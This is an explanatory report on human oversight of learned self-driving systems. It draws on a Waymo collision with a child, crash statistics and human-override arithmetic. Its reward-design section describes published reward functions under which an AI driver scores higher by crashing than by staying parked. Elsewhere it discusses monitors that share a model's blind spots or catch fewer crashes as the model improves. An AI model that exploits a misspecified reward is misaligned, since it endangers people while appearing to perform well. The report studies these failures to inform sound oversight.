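# Human oversight of machine-learning models in safety-critical driving

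## How learned driving systems work and who watches them

Automated driving hands some or all of the work of driving to sensors and software. Engineers used to write most of that software as explicit rules. Today they build much of it from machine-learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of recorded driving, and some of these models run cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It told the US Senate in February 2026 that its cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This raises the question of what is left for people to oversee if a model predicts and drives better than they do.

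Most of what is left lies outside the second or two in which a crash happens. One well-documented collision makes this easier to see.

### From a child between parked cars to the brakes

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north at 17 mph past a line of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth car in the line, went round to its front and ran into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

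*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which four modules deal with such a moment in turn. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) to produce a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity. Until part of the child emerges from behind the Suburban, that list contains only stopped cars. Prediction forecasts each object's path over the next several seconds, and the forecast path of a child moving fast towards the lane crosses the car's. Planning chooses a new trajectory, in this case hard braking. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering.

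Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the child as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the kinetic energy. That estimate comes from the developer, and it seems to take the approach to the child as given, which leaves open whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph there.

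An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with a single network that turns sensor input directly into steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole network at once, because the error in the final driving output propagates back through every layer. The appeal is that every part is trained to improve the driving output. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that in a chain, engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

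Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce how human drivers steered and used the pedals. The model then drives naturally in common situations but poorly in rare ones, where examples are few and people react inconsistently. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards safety margins, smoothness and a reduced need for intervention, often in simulated emergencies. This second phase could take a model past human performance, but it depends on a well-designed reward and a realistic simulator, and they count both among the unsolved difficulties.

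End-to-end systems are harder to diagnose than modular ones. After a collision like the one in Santa Monica, an engineer with a modular system can look up when the child entered the object list, what path the prediction module assigned her and when the planner triggered braking. A pure end-to-end network provides no such record, which is why *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) rates faults as considerably easier to trace in modular systems.

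In practice the designs overlap. Waymo trains its components jointly but keeps explicit objects and road maps between them, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It also runs a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is a runtime monitor, which is software that checks a driving system during operation and triggers a safe response.

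Many learned models in road safety do not drive. A crash-risk map estimates how many collisions to expect on each stretch of road, and an insurer's driver score uses data such as speed and hard braking to estimate how likely a customer is to make a claim. Both are predictive models, as is the module that forecasts a pedestrian's path for a self-driving car. Errors in the map or the score do harm slowly, and a person can check a single estimate before acting on it. A highway engineer can compare the map with a site visit before rebuilding a junction, and an insurer can review a disputed premium. Nobody can check a trajectory this way when the car will follow it within a fraction of a second.

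### Who has to watch the road

The usual classification of driving systems comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which differ in the person's role.

| Level | Who drives | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person | The person |
| 1, driver assistance | The person; the system steers or controls speed | The person |
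| 2, partial automation | The person; the system steers and controls speed | The person |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The system, with a person ready to take over on request |
| 4, high automation | The system, within stated conditions | The system |
| 5, full automation | The system, everywhere | The system |

Level 2 systems are driver-assistance systems, and Level 3 to 5 systems are automated driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, tells drivers that at Levels 0 to 2, "You Drive, You Monitor".

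The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, not what that person actually does, so someone who ignores the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The levels also don't measure the system's skill. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for products such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can complete an entire city trip unaided while the person behind the wheel remains responsible for watching it. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only briefly.

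Level 4 applies only within the operational design domain, the industry's term for the roads, weather, speeds and areas that the developer designed the system for. These limits can be very noticeable to a passenger. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported that a rider's short journey took over an hour because the car could not use highways.

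Driverless services have spread quickly in 2026. Waymo's service had reached 14 US cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By early November, Tesla was carrying passengers without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September.

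Tesla still sells supervised driving to customers, and other manufacturers have announced similar products. Waymo uses paid test drivers before moving to driverless service. It planned to begin in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Level 3 has fared worse. Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams in January 2026 in favour of a Level 2 system.

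The distinction between fleet vehicles and private cars is also starting to weaken. NHTSA still advises the public that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention. But in November, Tesla put the Cybercab on sale to private buyers, with deliveries possible from December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*).

### Five places where people oversee

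When a car has no driver, other people still oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it. A person who has the responsibility but not the control provides only an illusion of oversight. The paper distinguishes correcting a system in real time from redesigning it and from enforcing rules. For driving systems, people in five places do this work.

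**The supervising driver** is the person in the vehicle, whether a customer or a paid test driver, who must watch the system and intervene within seconds. A drive can go from fine to fatal in "a handful or two" of seconds, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. The driver can brake, steer or switch the system off, which affects only that car on that trip. The Santa Monica car had no supervising driver. If Waymo's 14 mph estimate is right, a driver who reacted only when the child appeared would have done worse than the software. But a driver could have helped earlier by noticing the school run and slowing down.

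**Remote assistance** operates on a timescale of minutes. A person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. Waymo's agent that morning was in Novi, Michigan, about 2,000 miles away. The agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. Such an agent can get a stopped car moving again or summon help, but cannot prevent a collision that happens within a second.

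**The developer's fleet monitoring** takes weeks and affects the most cars, because one software release changes how every car drives. NHTSA estimated that about 3,067 vehicles had the system involved in the Santa Monica incident. At Waymo, a learned model called the Critic reviews millions of miles a week and flags poor driving, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. The company then trains on better alternatives, tests the result in simulation and applies human judgement before release. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against a driving model "grading its own homework", but it said in 2025 that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model learned too little about school drop-offs, all three could share the gap, and engineers would have to find it some other way, such as from a rider's complaint.

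**The outside auditor** takes weeks or months to review a developer's data, tests and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Auditors cannot change the software, but they can withhold approval, ask for more tests or take a problem to the regulator. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities or vetted third parties be able to verify how developers collect and process data. It also recommends varying test scenarios at random, since manufacturers can tune a system to a known list. An audit covers only the version examined, and the next release may drive differently.

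**Regulators** can open an investigation quickly but usually take a long time to finish it. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the Santa Monica collision. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, published its preliminary account in March with the probable cause still undetermined. Regulators can force a recall, restrict a permit or refuse to widen the operating conditions. In California, for example, Waymo needed approval for a new passenger safety plan when it expanded those conditions, and applied on 28 January 2026 in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Some federal checks come only after launch, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA began examining Tesla's certification of the Cybercab on the day commercial service started, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

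### Distribution shift and unintended behaviour

All of these people look for two broad kinds of problems: situations the model's training did not cover, and driving that departs from what someone intended.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the situations it meets in use. In an example from the International Transport Forum, a company does most of its testing in a neighbourhood where testing is cheap, then deploys its cars in places that look different, where they drive worse. Shift can also arise over time, as road layouts and habits change while the model stays the same. It can occur without the car leaving its operating conditions. A street can lie well inside the approved area, in clear weather, and still present a scene with almost no counterpart in the training data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The car has room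 to pass, and only a broader understanding of the scene gives it a reason to turn round.

In the engineering sense, unintended behaviour is a departure from what the car's developer specified, such as braking later than the design requires. The developer is well placed to find such faults, at least where a specification exists. Imitation learning makes it less clear what was intended, because if the human drivers in the training data rolled through stop signs, the model may do so too, without anyone having decided that it should.

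In the legal and social sense, the car departs from what the law and the public expect, whether or not it meets the specification. A driverless Waymo broke Texas law when it passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Santa Monica collision is harder to judge. It happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in less than two seconds at 17 mph. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time. The car may have done exactly what its developer wanted, in which case comparing the logs with the specification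 would show no discrepancy, and any fault would lie in the specification itself.

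## Why a more accurate model can still need oversight

A person who steps in helps only when they are right and the model is wrong. On most of the prediction tasks that psychologists have studied, people are right less often than a simple formula. The case for oversight therefore has to rest on particular weaknesses of models, not on human judgement being better in general. Several of these weaknesses call for someone working at a desk rather than a driver.

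### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In every study the formula did at least as well, even though the clinicians had all the same data and often more. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that even a formula that gave every relevant factor equal weight often beat the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts and formulas did about equally well in roughly half the studies, and the experts were clearly better in only eight.

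Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that scoring rules were rarely better than a doctor's judgement, and that methods that missed fewer cases generally cleared fewer healthy people. Doctors may do as well as the rules because they have examined the patient and know things that a short scoring rule leaves out.

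Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone sensible will ignore it. Such facts are common in driving. For example, a person who lives near a school knows on which mornings parents double-park, but a model trained on a whole city's traffic may not capture that pattern. Meehl still did not think people should override formulas freely, because they can easily persuade themselves that the case at hand is special.

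*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) carefully measured how often such overrides help, using bail decisions in a large US city. An algorithm there recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge may overrule it. Lenient judges see more missed court dates and rearrests than strict ones, whatever their skill, so the study compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

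Those 10% had about as many years of experience as the rest, so seniority would not have identified them. They seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, and became harsher after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the sample included only 62 judges. Ten per cent of that is about six people, which is a small group from which to generalise about judges who override well.

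Evidence from a child-protection hotline is more encouraging. A software glitch there showed staff the wrong risk score for some calls, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, presumably because other information about the family did not fit the score. So people do sometimes recognize a case where they should overrule the model, although most of the judges saw far too many such cases.

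### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and a human driver does so in 2 of every 1,000, so the model makes half as many errors overall. Suppose also that 1 decision in 2,000 involves a firefighter directing traffic by hand, and that the model gets a fifth of these wrong while the person gets 1 in 100 wrong. The model is then 20 times more likely than the person to make an error in that situation. But these errors are just a tenth of the model's total, so fixing them all would lower its overall error rate only from 0.0010 to 0.0009.

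These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely, because learned models tend to be weakest in rare scenes, where errors affect the average least. These weaknesses are also hard to test for. The ITF notes that scenario tests can give assurance about common situations, but there is often too little data to build tests for rare ones. It also wants regulators to supplement simple comparisons of average risk with like-for-like ones, and to look at how risk shifts between groups of people. For example, a fleet could reduce total collisions by preventing many between cars, even if it hit slightly more children on foot.

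Someone therefore has to break the average down by category and choose the categories before the crash record contains enough cases to suggest them, because an engineer who has never thought about firefighters will not look up the model's error rate for them. It doesn't follow that a person should sit in the car, since that person would have to be present when the firefighter appeared and notice the model's mistake in time.

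### Rewarding the wrong thing

A trained driving model's accuracy is measured against a number its designer chose. In reinforcement learning, this number is the reward, which the system adds up over a whole drive and learns to maximise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 research publications and presents checks that need little more than arithmetic.

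One check on a reward function compares its score for a car that crashes halfway through a trip with its score for a car that stays parked. Suppose a designer awards 10 points per mile of progress and deducts 10 for a collision. On a five-mile trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 25 − 10 = 15 points and a parked car scores 0, so maximising points favours the crash. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of them scored crashing halfway above staying parked.

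Raising the penalty to 100 points puts the two drives in the right order, because the crash now scores −75. It still leaves the car extremely reckless. A second check looks for the chance of a successful trip, *p*, at which setting out is exactly as attractive as staying parked. A successful trip scores 50 points, so:

0 = 50*p* − 75(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6.

This car would accept any trip with less than a 40% risk of crashing. To move the break-even point to one crash per 500,000 miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers, the designer would need a penalty of about 5 million points. None of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which real-world standards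 hardly apply.)

A practical reason to keep the crash penalty small is that the car crashes constantly early in training, and with a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, designers also rewarded habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of results. These habits usually go with good driving, but penalising lane changes can make the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. If the reward omits passenger comfort, the system isn't trained to provide it. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This can hide a fault in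 the conditions the team tested and leave it in place everywhere else.

All of this work comes from research projects from 2021 or earlier. Commercial developers have had years to improve on it, and they add safeguards such as Waymo's separate validation layer, so the drunk-teenager result can't be assumed to describe cars now on the road. The more durable finding is that capable researchers published these reward functions without noticing what behaviour the functions rewarded. Better learning algorithms don't fix this, because a stronger optimiser maximises a mistaken reward more effectively. A person has to read the objective and work through a few cases by hand, which a developer or an outside auditor can do before any car is driven.

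The measures overseers use can also mislead. California requires developers to report how many miles their test cars drive per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off or the test driver takes over. A cautious test driver who takes over early prevents collisions but makes the miles-per-disengagement figure worse.

### One fault in every car

If 3,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new kind of road sign, about three of them will misread it. If 3,000 cars run identical software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the sign, the expected number of cars that misread it is also three, but either all 3,000 will misread it or none will.

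Fog or a badly marked junction will lead many human drivers to make mistakes at once, and two cars with the same software may behave differently when the light or traffic differs. Even so, errors are much more closely linked among cars in a fleet than among human drivers, and comparing average error rates does not reveal this difference.

Oversight matters because the harm from a fault depends on how quickly someone corrects it. Suppose every car in a fleet misreads a particular sign, and the fleet meets that sign 20 times a day. If the developer takes three weeks to find and correct the fault, the cars will misread the sign 420 times, compared with 20 times if it takes a day. The correction then reaches every car at once. A person who spots a pattern in fleet data and has the authority to suspend service can therefore prevent far more harm than a person supervising a single car.

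This kind of checking is more useful when the checker doesn't share the model's blind spots. Waymo's Critic may share them, since it is built on the same foundation model as the driving model it reviews. There is some evidence from medicine that people can help because they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than either kind alone, because their mistakes differed and tended to cancel out. These groups didn't have to respond within a second or two, so the result is much stronger support for having a panel of people review a model's driving than for relying on a person to brake in time.

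### How many miles it takes to see a rare harm

Counting crashes is the obvious way to find out whether a fleet has a serious fault, but it is very slow for fatal crashes.

Let *r* be the rate of deaths per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very nearly exp(−*rn*). To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, the clean record must be one that would occur no more than 5% of the time at that rate:

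exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

This is the rule of three. After *n* miles without a death, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The death rate there was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short even if none had involved a death, because 3 divided by 200 million is 1.5 per 100 million, which is above the 2013 rate. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

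The required distance is shortest when a fleet has had no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74, and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more miles if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile would need to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing this, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

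*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models rely on the Gaussian, or bell-curve, approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derive without that approximation. It also has little effect on the figures in billions, since a fleet would have at least 40 deaths over those distances. It does matter for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives only about 78 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives roughly 600 million miles for a good chance of success, which is a lot of driving but feasible for a large fleet.

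Another objection is that people already know something about a car before they put it on the road. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that we should ask how much the miles add to the confidence people already had. Suppose a fleet's true rate is either 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. Driving 100 million miles without a death is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began at even odds should now be 82% sure that the fleet has the lower rate, and someone who began at 90% should be nearly 98% sure. On this view, mileage is worth more, but only to people with sound reasons for their starting confidence. Those reasons come from tests, design analysis and the safety case, all of which somebody has to examine.

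Both calculations assume that *r* stays constant. But developers keep changing the software, so part of any long record comes from versions no longer in use. By the time there are enough deaths to reveal a fault, an update may have removed it or replaced it with a new one. Overseers need earlier signs, and the ITF suggests that data on near misses could provide some.

### When a person makes things worse

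A person overseeing a model can correct its faults, but can also spoil decisions that were right. When a model is very accurate, there are far more right decisions to spoil than faults to correct.

Let *e* be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overrides. Without oversight the error rate is *e*. With oversight it is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, where the first term counts the errors the person misses and the second counts the errors the person introduces. Oversight lowers the total only if

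*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The table shows this for two illustrative cases. In one, a person watches every decision of an accurate model. In the other, the person sees only flagged situations, where the model is often wrong.

| | Every decision | Flagged situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate, *e* | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Share of errors caught, *h* | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Highest *f* at which oversight breaks even | about 0.0005 | 0.175 |
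| Errors per 10,000 decisions, model alone | 10 | 2,000 |
| Errors per 10,000 decisions if *f* = 0.01 | 105 | 680 |

The last row describes a fairly good overseer, who wrongly overrides only 1 correct decision in 100. If this person oversees every decision, the number of errors rises about tenfold, but in flagged situations they remove two thirds of the errors.

Experiments on people working with AI show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that, in those results, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 where the human was the stronger partner and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research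 programme, puts the average shortfall at 0.35. Results vary enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task, and few of the tasks studied resemble driving.

The experiments also suggest why people do badly. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was better and too little when their insight was worse. This both lowers *h* and raises *f*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a "dominance trap" in seven clinical datasets where the AI was very strong. Escaping it depended on people knowing when their own judgement was reliable and on their errors differing from the model's.

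The inequality's assumptions don't always hold, and correcting them can raise or lower the tolerable *f*. One assumption is that a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad. If a missed error is 100 times worse, as hitting a child is worse than a needless stop, the tolerable *f* for someone watching every decision rises from 0.0005 to about 0.05. This is the best argument for a watchful driver in an accurate car, although needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Another assumption is that every catch repairs the error. If an overseer who sees the problem has time to avert the harm in only one case out of five, the tolerable *f* in flagged situations drops from 0.175 to 0.035.

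*h* can also fall as the model improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this with software as the overseer. They trained a simulated car to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and paired each version with the same runtime monitor, which braked when lidar showed a collision coming. Each version was tested in 2,400 scenarios. In the lightest traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the crashes that the second version would have had, but only 57% of those that the fifth and best version would have had. Training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and those that remained were harder for it to prevent.

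With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when the monitor was off, but 18% more often when it was on. The simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that such a reversal can happen. A human overseer could face the same problem if the errors that remain after training are also hard for people to see. Loss of vigilance would lower *h* further, since a person who almost never sees a fault stops looking for one.

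### Where a person can help

A supervising driver is most useful while a system is immature, because the system's error rate is high. The inequality is then easy to satisfy, and a paid test driver can prevent crashes that the software would cause. As the system improves, the driver has fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to interfere. At some point the driver starts to do net harm, unless wrong overrides are very rare or do very little harm. Finding that point requires measuring *h* and *f* for real drivers, so a developer that reports only its model's error rate has not provided enough information to locate it.

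Review before release looks much better by the same arithmetic. Suppose 1 release in 20 contains a serious fault, reviewers find half of these, and letting a faulty release through does 20 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a good one. The reviewers could then hold back about half of all the good releases before they did more harm than good. They also have days to decide instead of a second, and each fault they catch would otherwise have gone into every car. The figures are only illustrative, and delaying a release that would have made the cars safer leads to crashes it could have prevented, but reviewers have a much larger margin for error than the driver does.

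A person can do well in flagged situations if there is time to act, but these situations may account for only a small share of the model's errors. In the firefighter example, the difficult scene produced a tenth of the model's errors, so a person who caught 70% of those and never wrongly intervened would cut the total by 7%. Flags can also be unreliable, because a model that is badly wrong may show no sign of uncertainty, and detectors that look for unfamiliar scenes raise false alarms. Some warnings therefore have to come from outside the car, such as from a fire dispatcher, a school calendar or a passenger's complaint.

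## How learned models compare with human drivers

The best evidence that a machine can drive better than people comes from crash records, not from tests of prediction. Few researchers have asked people and models to predict the same traffic scenes. People did better in most of the tests that exist, but they were compared with general-purpose AI models, not the software that drives cars.

### Predicting the same scene

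*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) tested five licensed drivers on 115 two-second dashcam clips of city streets at night. Each clip cut to black just as a marked pedestrian either stepped into the road or didn't, and the viewer had to guess which. The drivers were right 88% of the time on average. On the same clips, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so answering "no" every time would have scored 72%, higher than Gemini's score. The gap between drivers and models was wider for the error that matters most to a pedestrian, which is missing someone about to cross. The drivers spotted 86% of these people, ChatGPT 66% and Gemini 53%.

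The comparison included only five drivers, and results varied a lot between cities. ChatGPT got all 20 Tokyo clips right, while the drivers averaged 87% there. Specialised models might do better than chatbots. Takken and You cite one that reached 89% and 93% on two standard datasets, about the same as the drivers' level. However, those datasets are almost entirely daytime footage, and the five drivers were not tested on them.

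Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, tested the easier skill of describing what is already happening. People and models saw a few frames from a moving car and answered questions such as whether it was accelerating or following another vehicle. The best of more than 25 models scored 57%, against 62.5% for people. Much of that gap may come from the format. The best score was 65% among people who saw the frames as an animation, but 56% among people who saw them as a grid of stills, as the models did. Only eight people took part, and the models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

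The gap was much larger in *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about driving scenes that covers prediction and planning as well as perception. Human experts got 96% right. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, got 62% right before training on the dataset and 73% after. A much larger model would probably have done better.

One test seems to favour a learned model over human drivers. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten people with certificates in defensive driving watched videos of 726 collisions and marked when they would have started to react. The median was 1.7 seconds before impact. A model from Nexar, a dashcam company, gave a warning 3.9 seconds before impact on average in the company's own test videos.

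Early warnings alone don't show that a model can recognize danger, since an alarm that was always on would also warn early. Two older models in the same comparison predicted collisions more than nine seconds ahead, which Goldshmidt and colleagues call physically implausible, and they were barely better than chance at telling dangerous clips from ordinary ones. Nexar's model was far better at this, but in one set of trials about a fifth of its alarms were false. Half the clips in the company's test set contained a collision or a near miss. These events are much rarer in ordinary driving, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of alarms on the road.

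There seems to be no published study comparing people with models at scoring crash risk. The closest research, on urban cycling, is described in *Safety in Traffic Management Systems* (2023) and found that people's sense of danger at particular places did not match the actual risk. A model fitted to crash records might well do better, and Meehl's findings about formulas and experts support this, but it is an inference. It also seems that no one has tested people against the prediction module of a car in service, which has to forecast exact paths and not just whether somebody will cross.

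A self-driving car can crash less often than a human driver without predicting better, because it can't be drunk or distracted by a phone and its sensors cover every direction at once. Its crash record reflects all these factors.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. Those figures imply roughly the following crash counts.

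| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is an imprecise estimate because it is based on only three serious crashes. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce an average of 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, it would still have had three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval. Since 8.8 is 15% of 58, the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which would still be a very large improvement, or as high as 99%.

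The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, presumably including the child in Santa Monica, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 expected to 88, so these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver hit the Waymo from behind.

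All of these comparisons depend on how Waymo calculates the human rate. It starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

One adjustment accounts for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the human injury rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no good estimate of how many such crashes go unreported. If some do, those two comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

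The other adjustment is for location. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive. This matters most in San Francisco, where the adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Waymo can't match its comparison with human drivers by time of day because mileage estimates are annual averages, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist. Police data would not list an untouched car as involved either, so the exclusion applies equally to human drivers, but it could hide a kind of harm that driverless cars cause more often than human drivers do.

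The human crash rate covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses this rate because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. A lower crash rate than that average doesn't show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo compares its software with an attentive driver in simulation, as it did after the Santa Monica collision, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

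### The insurance institute's count

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing from the driverless count those that an ordinary person would not have reported, rather than by adding estimated crashes to the human count.

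The analysis began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The analysis then excluded 239 because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had unusable descriptions, which left 736.

For each crash description, the three researchers asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police" if the car had no costly sensors and no well-known company name on its side? They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They treated "maybe" as yes, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars. They counted 159 crashes,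 or 22%, as reportable, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no driver.

The human-driver data covered police-reported crashes in the same metropolitan areas and years, again excluding freeways. Drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

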